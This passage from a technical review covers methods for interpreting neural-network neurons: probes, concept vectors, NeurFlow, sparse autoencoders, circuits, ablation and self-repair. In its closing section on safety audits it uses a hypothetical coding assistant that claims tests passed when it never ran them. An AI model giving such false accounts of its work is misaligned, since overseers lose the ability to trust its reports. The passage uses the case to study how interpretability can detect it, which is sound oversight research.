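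For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three such neurons in one layer. Each neuron responded more strongly to some unrelated inputs than to "social security", but the sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Suppose, for example, that the phrase gives each of the three neurons an activation of 1, while any other phrase gives at most one of them an activation of up to 2.5 and leaves the others at zero. No threshold on a single neuron can pick out "social security", but a threshold on the sum can, because the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2.5 for any other phrase. Separating phrases this way is easier because, as noted earlier, two of them never end at the same token.

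A probe can need several neurons even without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A three-neuron probe would then do much better than a one-neuron probe, although all three neurons are monosemantic. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, calls such representations compositional and considers them very favourable for interpretability, because one can understand each component separately. One can tell composition from superposition by examining each neuron on inputs that don't contain the whole concept. The soccer neuron should still respond to male soccer players, whereas a neuron in superposition should respond to unrelated things.

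Probes also depend heavily on the examples that lack the concept. If a data set for "politician" contains only people's names, the probe may pick a neuron that responds to politics in general. If the examples without the concept are random tokens, it may pick a neuron that responds to people. Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were for section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

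A sparse probe also does not list all the neurons that carry a concept. It is fitted to use the smallest useful group, so it can leave out a neuron that duplicates one already selected. To find the others, a researcher can remove the selected neurons and fit the probe again. This probably matters more in large models. Ablating a single neuron for French text raised prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest.

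### Concept vectors

Probing requires labelled examples, so the researcher has to guess the concept first. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, start from the target neuron's own inputs instead. They studied a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV3, which has 2,048 neurons, using 130 images from each ImageNet class. Their method has four steps:

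1. Take the 100 images that activate the target neuron most, and record the average activation of every neuron in the layer on each one.
2. Group images with similar activity by hierarchical clustering, and count the groups. The researcher chooses the distance at which merging stops.
3. Cluster the images again with k-means, using that number of groups, and remove outliers and groups with fewer than five images.
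4. Average the layer's activity over each remaining group, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the group's concept vector.

The vector gives each neuron in the layer a weight. To read the concept in a new image, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds the results. In the four-neuron example, the vector for feature 1-2 is (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. The sum is 1.41 for that feature alone, 0.71 for a feature that shares one of its neurons, and 0 for feature 3-4. It is also 1.41 when features 1-3 and 2-4 occur together, so a weighted sum doesn't remove the limit on simultaneous features.

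Neuron 35 in this layer responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method produced a vector for each. Feature visualisation for the whole neuron gave an image that people could not interpret. The apple vector instead gave round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the sports vector gave large green areas like playing fields. A third group, three images of net-like patterns, was too small to keep. For neuron 1, the number of concepts depended on the chosen distance. A small distance separated scuba divers from other underwater scenes, while a larger one merged them.

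O'Mahony and colleagues asked eight people, three of them experts, to judge concepts from the layer's first eight neurons. In four questions, participants had to find the image that did not belong, and they were right every time. They also agreed with the researchers' labels 97% of the time, or in 31 of 32 answers. These are good results for a small test, but it did not compare the vectors' images with those chosen by the neurons themselves, so it doesn't measure how much the vectors improved on the neurons.

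The images used to compute the vectors are also a selected sample. For neuron 35, only 52 of the original 100 images remained after the third step. The two vectors may describe those 52 well, but the neuron was strongly active for the other 48 too. Before concluding that a neuron responds to two concepts, a researcher should examine the discarded images and check whether either vector responds to them.

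### Neuron groups in NeurFlow

A concept vector gives weight to every neuron that is active when the concept is present, whether or not the network uses that neuron to detect it. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, select neurons by what happens when they are switched off. They study one image class at a time in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1. They cut the class's images into patches of different sizes and record the 50 patches that activate a target neuron most. They then consider what would happen to this list if they knocked out a set S of neurons in the layer before. The loss is the share of the original patches that would still be among the top 50:

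L(S) = |V ∩ V_S| / |V|,

where V is the original list and V_S is the list after the knock-out. If only 10 of the 50 patches remain, the loss is 0.2. The target's core concept neurons are the set of at most τ upstream neurons with the lowest loss.

Testing every possible set would take too long, so NeurFlow estimates each upstream neuron's importance with integrated gradients. This method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in small steps, averages the rate at which the target's activation changes, and multiplies that average by the neuron's activation. If the target were a weighted sum, this score would equal the upstream neuron's entry in the contribution vector. NeurFlow keeps the τ neurons with the largest absolute scores, where τ is usually 16.

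To deal with polysemanticity, NeurFlow next sorts the target's 50 patches into input groups (Cao and colleagues call them semantic groups) by how similarly the patches activate the layer before. It calculates each core neuron's importance separately for each input group. It also sorts the core neurons' own top patches into input groups and clusters these groups across neurons. Two neurons belong to the same neuron group if they have input groups in the same cluster. A polysemantic neuron can therefore belong to several neuron groups, one for each of its meanings.

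To read a group's concept in a new image, Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's activation by its highest value on the data set and take the geometric mean:

M = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n),

where the r's are the rescaled activations. Three neurons at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85 give a score of 0.85. If the third drops to 0.01, the score falls to 0.19, although the ordinary average would still be 0.57. This makes it hard for one strongly active polysemantic neuron to produce a false alarm. The disadvantage is that a single neuron placed in the wrong group can hide a concept that all the others detect.

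In one of several tests of the core neurons, Cao and colleagues compared the core sets of 50 target neurons with 100 random sets each. A random set had a lower loss in only a few cases, and by a negligible amount. The upstream neurons with the largest weights were a stronger baseline. NeurFlow's average loss was lower than theirs by 0.082 in ResNet-50 and by 0.013 in GoogLeNet. Out of 50 patches, that is a difference of about four in ResNet-50 and less than one in GoogLeNet, so choosing the neurons with the largest weights worked almost as well in GoogLeNet.

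The core neurons also mattered to the networks' predictions. Masking them in one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy on the chosen classes to almost zero, while masking the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons and masking the rest preserved much more accuracy than keeping a random set, and with 20 or more core neurons per target, the drop in accuracy was negligible. But these results only show which neurons matter to a class as a whole. They would be the same if NeurFlow had found the right neurons but sorted them into the wrong groups.

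Cao and colleagues tested the grouping itself in one example, where ResNet-50 mistakes some pictures of flowers for bees. NeurFlow found neuron groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Masking the petal or background group changed the prediction for these pictures, but masking random neurons did not. The researchers then searched for the images in which masking each of these two groups lowered the bee score most, and found petals for the petal group and green backgrounds for the background group. This supports the groups' labels better than overall accuracy does. However, masking a polysemantic neuron removes all its meanings at once, and random neurons are a weak control because most have little to do with bees. A better control would be to mask another group that matters as much to the bee score, and check that this affects pictures with petals less than masking the petal group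 does.

### Learned groups in sparse autoencoders

The methods so far build a group of neurons around one concept, one target neuron or one class. A sparse autoencoder learns groups for a whole layer at once. It writes the layer's activity x as

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e,

where each d is a direction and each f is the strength of one feature, usually zero. The constant b is the same for every input, and e is the error, the part of the activity that the features fail to reproduce.

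The main advantage of an SAE is coverage. It doesn't require a researcher to guess a concept or choose a neuron, and it can find concepts that never appear among any neuron's strongest inputs. Its coverage is still limited by its training data and its fixed number of features. Arora and colleagues also point to two faults in how SAEs divide up concepts. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several narrower features. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover, so a researcher who reads only the general feature will miss them. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might stay inactive on one particular S-word. Hand-built groups avoid absorption if the researcher fits them to a concept with labelled examples, but they need a new set of examples for every concept.

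The second difference is the error e. Replacing a layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction slightly changes the network being studied, and in DUNE's comparison this slightly reduced accuracy. A probe or a concept vector leaves the network's activity unchanged, so it introduces no such error. However, it doesn't account for the rest of the activity, whereas the size of e at least shows how much an SAE has left out.

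An SAE's reconstruction error can be a useful warning when too many features are active. Suppose an SAE has learned all six features of the four-neuron layer and computes the strength of feature 1-2 as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the same rule for the other pairs. If one feature is present, the SAE gives it a strength of 1 and the other five a strength of 0. If features 1-2 and 3-4 are both present, all six get a strength of 1, and the reconstruction is (3, 3, 3, 3) when the true activity is (1, 1, 1, 1). The SAE hasn't identified the features, but the large error shows that the reading is wrong. Adding up neurons 1 and 2 gives no such warning, because the total is 2, the same as when feature 1-2 is present alone.

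Stability is harder to compare. SAE training starts from random weights and depends on several settings, so two runs can produce different features. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used non-negative matrix factorisation instead, partly because they consider SAEs too sensitive to such settings. This method also represents activity as a sum of learned directions, but allows no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths. It suits neurons with a ReLU, whose activations are never negative.

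Hierarchical clustering, by contrast, gives the same groups every time it runs on the same images. But concept vectors can change with the merging distance, and NeurFlow's groups can change with the number of core neurons, so these methods are repeatable but not necessarily robust. Different definitions of importance also select different neurons. NeurFlow's choices scored 0.72 to 0.79 for agreement with one existing method for finding important neurons, but only 0.49 to 0.56 with another, where 1 is perfect agreement. A good check for any of these methods, including SAEs, is to build the groups separately on two halves of the probing set and see whether the same groups appear.

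### Circuits of raw neurons

A successful probe shows that some neurons contain information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. More recent work on language models therefore tries to find the units responsible for a particular behaviour, which together form a circuit. This work has often used SAE features as the units because researchers expected circuits of raw neurons to be too large. Arora and colleagues tested this expectation on Llama 3.1 8B with a standard set of subject-verb agreement tasks. For example, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is".

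They gave each unit a score for how much it affected the model's preference for the right verb, kept the units with the highest scores, and fixed all others at their average activations. To measure how well the remaining circuit worked, they used

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the model's average preference for the right verb over the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every unit is fixed at its average. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3.6, and the baseline is 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked the opposite case, fixing the circuit's own units and leaving the rest free. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model's preference should then fall to the baseline.

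Around 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect on both tests, matching the SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP layer's output instead of neurons, which required circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues removed the rest of the difference by calculating the scores with RelP, a more accurate method. RelP replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations when it traces an effect back to individual neurons, but the final tests used the original model.

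In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name another state's capital. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron from the capital group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

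These results are good evidence that one can trace a behaviour through raw neurons without first training an SAE, but they are less informative about what each neuron means. The verb tasks use a few sentence patterns, so most of a polysemantic neuron's other concepts probably never occur in them. A neuron that responds to plural subjects and to chemical formulas would work well in an agreement circuit, because none of the sentences contain formulas. The absence of competing features also made joint reading possible in the four-neuron example, but here it results from the choice of task.

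The circuits are also hard for a person to follow. The six groups contain only 23 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily. In the verb tasks, reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections between neurons. Researchers therefore still need to sort neurons into groups, even if they prefer neurons to SAE features.

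### What people can recognise

Colin and colleagues tested whether people find directions made from several neurons easier to understand than single neurons. Their three experiments had 481 participants, who gave 16,835 answers about ResNet-50 and another image classifier, VGG16. Some participants were tested on 80 neurons from the network, and others on 80 directions derived from those neurons. Each participant saw nine images that activated a neuron or direction strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. People did better with the directions in all three experiments, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

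For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, found ten directions in the layer's activity on those images, and tested the one that was most often the strongest. This direction resembles a concept vector more than an SAE feature, since it is derived only from one neuron's top images. The experiments are direct evidence that grouping neurons around a target neuron makes the target's main pattern clearer. They don't show whether its rarer concepts also become clearer, because the other nine directions were not tested.

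Participants can sometimes choose the right image in this task without noticing the feature the neuron responds to. For example, if a neuron responds to fish scales and the weak examples all show dogs, they can simply choose the picture of a fish. Colin and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in the second experiment by controlling for the categories of the images. An earlier version of the paper, *Local vs distributed representations*, reports that the advantage of directions over neurons did not change significantly, but also that the control was only partly successful.

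Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later measured how often people can choose correctly by elimination. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it responds to. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right in 60% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and in 53.6% of trials for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. An accuracy of 80% is therefore weaker evidence that people understood a unit than it appears. The comparison between neurons and directions may still hold, since both used the same task, but elimination might be easier for one of them. Nobody has yet run the control separately for neurons and directions.

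The 2026 study avoids the problem by asking participants to click on the part of a new image that activates an SAE feature. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Across six vision transformers, the typical score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a model trained with class labels, so people can often locate what an SAE feature responds to. Their confidence was a poor guide to these scores. When participants described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score. The study did not test neurons, so it can't show how much the SAEs helped.

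How much people gain from combining neurons should depend on how widely a network spreads its concepts. Colin and colleagues measured this in the 2024 work with a score for each direction d in a layer of p neurons:

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries, which are never negative, and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The score is 1 if the direction uses only one neuron and 0 if it uses all of them equally. In the four-neuron layer, a direction that uses two neurons equally scores 0.59. ResNet-50's directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's. When participants judged single neurons, the two networks seemed about equally interpretable, but when they judged directions, ResNet-50 came out ahead.

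These findings are consistent with those of Arora and colleagues. A neuron can be one of a few hundred that control a particular behaviour even if people can't tell what it means from the inputs that activate it most strongly. So whether raw neurons are good enough depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to find out which units produce a given answer can work with neurons directly and check the result by ablation. But claiming that a particular concept is present in an unfamiliar input requires a group of units that has passed tests on varied data, including inputs that combine several of the concepts those units respond to.

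## When neighbouring units suggest the wrong meaning

A neighbouring unit can pass every statistical threshold and still suggest the wrong concept. This can happen because the inputs used to compute correlations mix concepts together, or because a label describes what activates a unit, which is often a poor guide to what the unit does. Researchers can find most of these errors by changing the inputs or the network and checking what happens, although ablation, the most common way of changing the network, can also mislead.

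### Concepts that occur together

Suppose a target neuron is active equally often for dogs and for cars. One of its neighbours is active on 80% of the car images and 5% of the dog images. If both units are active on a new image, the probability that a car activated the target neuron rises from 0.50 to

0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94.

Now suppose many of the dogs in the image collection were photographed in cars, and the neighbour is active on 60% of the dog images. The same calculation gives 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.57, which is little better than guessing. The neighbour may still detect cars as reliably as before. If it is active on 80% of images with a car and 5% of images without one, it will be active on 60% of the dog images when about 73% of them contain a car. The neighbour's activity can therefore correctly indicate a car in an image where the target neuron is responding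 to the dog.

Better neighbours would hardly help. A perfect car detector would be active on all the car images and 73% of the dog images, which gives a probability of 0.58, and ten such detectors would give the same probability as one. In the first collection, by contrast, a second neighbour with the same rates and independent errors would raise the probability from 0.94 to 0.996, but a near-duplicate of the first neighbour would add nothing.

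The result also depends on how often each concept activates the target neuron. If dogs account for 90% of its activations and the neighbour keeps its original rates of 80% for cars and 5% for dogs, an active neighbour raises the probability of "car" only to 0.64. So an interpretation that is reliable on the probing set can fail on other inputs even though neither unit has changed.

One warning sign is that the neighbour's activation rate on dog images varies a lot between image sources. To check, the researcher can collect or build images that contain only one of the concepts, such as dogs on lawns and empty cars. A neighbour that detects cars should be active on about 5% of the dog images without cars. If it is active on 60% of them, it also responds to something about dogs, so the label "car" is incomplete. In images that contain both, the researcher can cover the dog or the car and see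 which change lowers the target neuron's activation.

The same test works for text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined a GPT-2 XL neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week". The neuron was consistently active for "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended not to activate for days of the week that did not follow "on". Because weekdays so often come after "on", testing the label on examples from a corpus would make it seem more accurate than it is.

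Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a negligible impact" and "a drastic impact", and found that the neuron was about as active for large changes as for small ones. They inspected 100 labels of neurons that were also active for things outside the label, and in at least six cases those things included the label's opposite. Such labels are partly right but too narrow, and a researcher who relied on one would misinterpret the neuron's activity whenever it responded to the opposite.

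### The same trigger, a different role

Two neurons can be active on the same tokens but have opposite effects. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, some neurons raise the probability that the next token is a year, and others lower it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons that lower the probability are active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the two kinds together give the model a better-calibrated estimate.

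A researcher can tell predicting neurons from suppressing neurons by their outgoing weights. At the end of a transformer, a matrix U converts the residual stream into a score (logit) for each possible next token. If a neuron has outgoing weights v, the product Uv gives how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's logit when active, ignoring later layers and the final rescaling. A neuron that predicts years has a few large positive entries for years, while one that suppresses them has large negative entries for the same tokens. In five versions of GPT-2 Medium, predicting neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and suppressing neurons became much more common at the very end. Copying a label from one neuron to another with the same triggers is therefore especially risky in the last layers.

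Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, need an extra step because their neurons are gated. A gated neuron has two sets of incoming weights, g and w, and its activation is

a = σ(g·x) × (w·x),

where x is the rescaled residual stream. The second factor can be negative, and then the neuron subtracts its outgoing weights from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both w and v leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Two neurons that differ only in this way have perfectly opposite activations and perfectly opposite outgoing weights, yet they add exactly the same thing to the stream. In gated models it is therefore safer to compare the products a × v on real inputs than to compare v alone.

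Gerstner and Schütze also compared what each neuron reads with what it writes, using the cosine similarity between w and v in 12 models. In the early-middle layers, neurons tended to strengthen the direction they detected. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons, and about half of those in layers 7 to 11, wrote to a direction close to one they read. In the last few layers of the models, the typical similarity was slightly negative, and some neurons clearly weakened the direction they detected. So two neurons that detect the same direction at different depths may have opposite effects on it.

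Weights can't establish a neuron's role without further tests. Neurons whose weights look unrelated may respond similarly, and Gerstner and Schütze found many gated neurons whose two sets of incoming weights seem to detect one concept in two different ways. Conversely, similar vectors can represent related but different concepts, such as Ireland and Dublin.

The words a neuron promotes or suppresses can mislead too. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four language models judge whether statements were true. They selected units whose outgoing weights strongly promoted or suppressed words connected with truth or falsity. One or two neurons in each model mattered most, and giving them the values they take on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. Some of the other selected units had no effect on the answer and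 others pushed the model towards the wrong one, although their words also concerned truth and falsity.

A researcher should change the target neuron and its neighbour separately, on the same inputs, and check whether both changes move the output in the same direction. If turning off one neuron lowers the probability of a year and turning off the other raises it, the two have different roles, even if their activations are highly correlated.

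### Labels that depend on each other

A neighbour's label can also be wrong, or can come from the same evidence as the target neuron's label. Suppose a researcher labels a neighbour "car" after looking at 20 images, then uses that label to confirm that the target neuron responds to cars in the same 20 images. If every image also shows a road, both units may be detecting roads, and the labels would agree only because they repeat the same mistake. A labelling model that is given the target's label first can make the problem worse by reusing it for the neighbour.

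To avoid this, the researcher can split the probing set, using one part to find the neighbours and another to label them. Whoever writes the neighbours' labels should not see the target neuron's examples or its label. New inputs also help because people who control a network or its data may be able to manipulate the pictures others use to interpret its neurons.

Independent labels still need a comparison with randomly chosen units. Huang and colleagues provide one for GPT-2 XL. They took 300 written labels and trained a probe to predict, from a few neurons in the same layer, whether a phrase fitted the label. In one condition the neurons had labels with similar meanings, and in the other they were random. The F1 scores were:

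| Neurons in the probe | Similar labels | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A set of 16 neighbours scores 0.73, but 16 random neurons score almost as well. This is probably because the probe learns the concept from its labelled training examples and can find traces of it in almost any 16 neurons of the layer. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the shrinking difference to the first few neurons already including most of the relevant ones. Under either explanation, neighbours give a label little support unless they score clearly higher than the same number of random units. Ideally, the random units should also come from the same layers and be active about as often as the neighbours, since units that are almost never active are easy to outscore.

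### How often written labels are wrong

For this comparison, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 labels from the best-scoring neurons of Bills and colleagues, about 1,700 of which had labels that scored at least 0.8. They tested the labels by predicting when each neuron is active and by intervening on the network.

For the first test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the label. On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron. Of the phrases that activated a neuron, only 50% fitted its label. The combined F1 score was 0.56. Phrases that fitted labels about spelling or other aspects of form activated the neuron 78% of the time, compared with 62% for labels about meaning.

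These error rates are high for labels that were supposed to be the best available, and labels made by the same method also did poorly in later tests by Kopf and colleagues. But the test by Huang and colleagues is strict, because it counts any activation above zero, so even a weak response to something outside the label is an error. The 50% figure also depends on how many phrases of each kind the test set contains. Most of the unexpected activations were for coherent concepts unrelated to the label, as expected if the neurons are polysemantic and the label covers only one of their concepts.

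The original scores did not predict the labels' F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). This may be partly because all the original scores fell in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1. Huang and colleagues give a more basic reason, which is that the original score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with high activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001" but responds only to "2000". Only an excerpt that contains "2001" can reveal the mistake. If one random excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

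The second test was whether the network uses a neuron as its label suggests. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a set of neurons carries the year, then giving those neurons the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues grouped the labels into broad concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, and designed two tasks for each. They swapped the activations of between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons, starting with those whose labels had the highest scores for the concept.

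On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons. Only the number labels did better. Choosing neurons whose activity tracked the relevant tokens worked much better than either method. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So some neurons carried the concepts, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

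The broad concepts may have made the labels look worse than they are. Huang and colleagues note that "numerical values" could describe both an early neuron that detects a number and a later one that compares two numbers. Swapping the early neuron may not affect a comparison task even if its label is accurate. They also found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected. Arora and colleagues later found neurons that did this in Llama 3.1 8B, but they first selected neurons that influenced the answer, then looked at their descriptions.

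*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related distinction for written descriptions of a model's internal activity. One way to check a description is to have another model reconstruct the original activity from it. A good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the activity, but the description may still be wrong about what that activity does in the model, and checking that requires an intervention.

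### Meanings that change with strength

A neighbour may also match the target neuron at one level of activation and mislead at another. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, by Black, Sharkey and colleagues, explains how this can happen. In a network with ReLU neurons, each neuron is off below its threshold and on above it. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds constants. The region of activity where this holds is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Strengthening a layer's activity keeps its direction but can move it into a different polytope, where a different set of later neurons is on.

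Suppose a target neuron with activation s feeds two later neurons. The first has activation ReLU(s) and favours the answer "cat", and the second has activation ReLU(3s − 6) and favours "car". When s is 1, their activations are 1 and 0, and the target neuron supports "cat". When s is 5, they are 5 and 9, and it mainly supports "car". A researcher who looked only at the target neuron's strongest activations would call it a car neuron and misinterpret its moderate activations.

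In the scaling experiments on InceptionV1 described earlier, the new label was often related to the old one. For instance, scaling up the activity for a cougar changed the network's label to "cheetah". The results only partly matched the researchers' expectation that the label would change mainly where the activity crossed many polytope boundaries in a short distance. When they scaled activity down, the boundaries were densest about halfway to zero. The boundaries became sparser as they scaled activity up, but the label still changed, so the number of boundaries doesn't show how far one can trust a label as activity increases.

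These experiments went well outside the normal range of activity, as Black and colleagues acknowledge. They also found directions in a layer of GPT-2 Small that seemed to keep largely one meaning across many polytopes. There is thus no reason to assume that most neurons change meaning with the strength of their activity, but it is worth checking for a given neuron.

Gerstner and Schütze describe a case that occurs on ordinary text, involving a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B that affects the word "again". Its strong activations, positive or negative, counteract the signal about "again" already in the residual stream. But when "again" is weakly present, for example after "once", the neuron has a weak negative activation that adds to the signal. A label based on the strong activations, such as "cancels the current signal about *again*", would be wrong for the weak ones.

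To check whether a neuron's meaning changes with its activation strength, a researcher can divide its activations into bands and search for neighbours separately in each. If the closest neighbours in the middle band differ from those in the top band, each band needs its own label. The researcher can then raise and lower the neuron's activation within its usual range and measure the effect on the output. If a small increase makes one answer more likely and a larger increase makes another more likely, the neuron's role depends on how strongly it activates.

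### What ablation can hide

Several of these tests change a unit and measure the effect on the output. The unit may matter even if the output hardly changes, because later units can compensate for the change.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters compensates for the loss of a layer. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding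 that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, on general text. They compared a head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token with the change in that logit after ablating the head. If a head directly adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. This compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head, so multiplying every ablation result by the same factor can't correct for it.

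Some of the compensation doesn't involve other units at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new divisor S′ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda show that, for a head that affects only the final stream, the logit changes by

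(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of compensation. Small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head's effect account for another part, and these sets differ between prompts.

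They doubted that compensation has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, at least for the true-or-false task. In their account, the compensating units do not switch on after an ablation. They were already opposing the ablated neuron, and they stop opposing it once its signal is gone. To show this, the researchers changed the important neurons in steps. They write λ = 1 for a neuron's normal value, λ = −1 for its value on the opposite statement, and λ = 0 for the midpoint. A later unit's contribution to the right answer is then approximately

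E(λ) = c + γλ,

where c and γ are constants for that unit and c can differ between true and false statements. For example, if c is 1 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −1 in the normal model, +1 when the important neuron is at its midpoint, and +3 when that neuron's signal is reversed. Someone who saw only the normal model and one ablation might think that a backup had switched on, although the unit followed the same rule throughout.

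Of the 81 units that the important neurons could affect, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range, which is good evidence against a sudden switch. However, the units came from a search for clear vocabulary about truth and falsity, so the share that oppose the important neurons may differ elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small on another task. They attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to the change in the divisor, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two groups ablated different kinds of unit in different ways, and it is not yet clear how much of the disagreement this explains.

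The same work shows why the replacement value matters. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Fixing it at 2 removes the information about which statement the model was given. Setting it to zero puts it below its value for the false statement. Measured from 2, this reverses the neuron's signal on the true statement and doubles its size, making the right answer less likely. On the false statement, it doubles the existing signal for "false" and so makes the right answer more likely.

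In a more informative test, the researcher sets the neuron to several values within its normal range and records the output at each. They can then repeat the test with later units fixed at their original activations, so those units can't compensate, and compare the results. If the neuron has near-duplicates, ablating them all together also helps, because any one of them may be enough to preserve the output. If the output still doesn't change, the neuron probably has little influence on that behaviour, but it may be important on inputs that require different behaviour.

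## What safety claim a set of neuron readings can support

Even a label that passes all these tests describes only a neuron, while a safety audit has to reach a conclusion about a model. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes reports that a program passed tests the assistant never ran. Auditors find 20 neurons that are active when this happens and label each one, for example "test not run" or "claim of success". They could then make any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the neurons respond to false test reports, that the neurons help cause these reports, or that the assistant has no other mechanism for producing them.

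### Three kinds of claim

A response claim is that a unit is active when some concept is present. Supporting it requires the unit's activations on labelled inputs, including inputs that resemble examples of the concept but don't contain it. Even a well-supported response claim shows little about whether a model is dangerous, because a model needs a concept of deception to summarise a spy novel. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) gives the example that a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan would probably activate when the model writes about the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Similarly, the 20 neurons might respond to any mention of tests that nobody ran. The auditors should therefore compare false reports with honest ones in which the assistant admits that it skipped the tests.

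A causal claim is that the unit helps to produce a behaviour, and supporting it requires changing the unit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, propose three scores for this. Let M be a measure of the behaviour, such as the share of test scenarios in which the assistant makes a false report, and let S be a set of units. Then

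necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(full model),

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(full model),

specificity = effect of ablating S on the behaviour / sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours,

where all effects count as positive.

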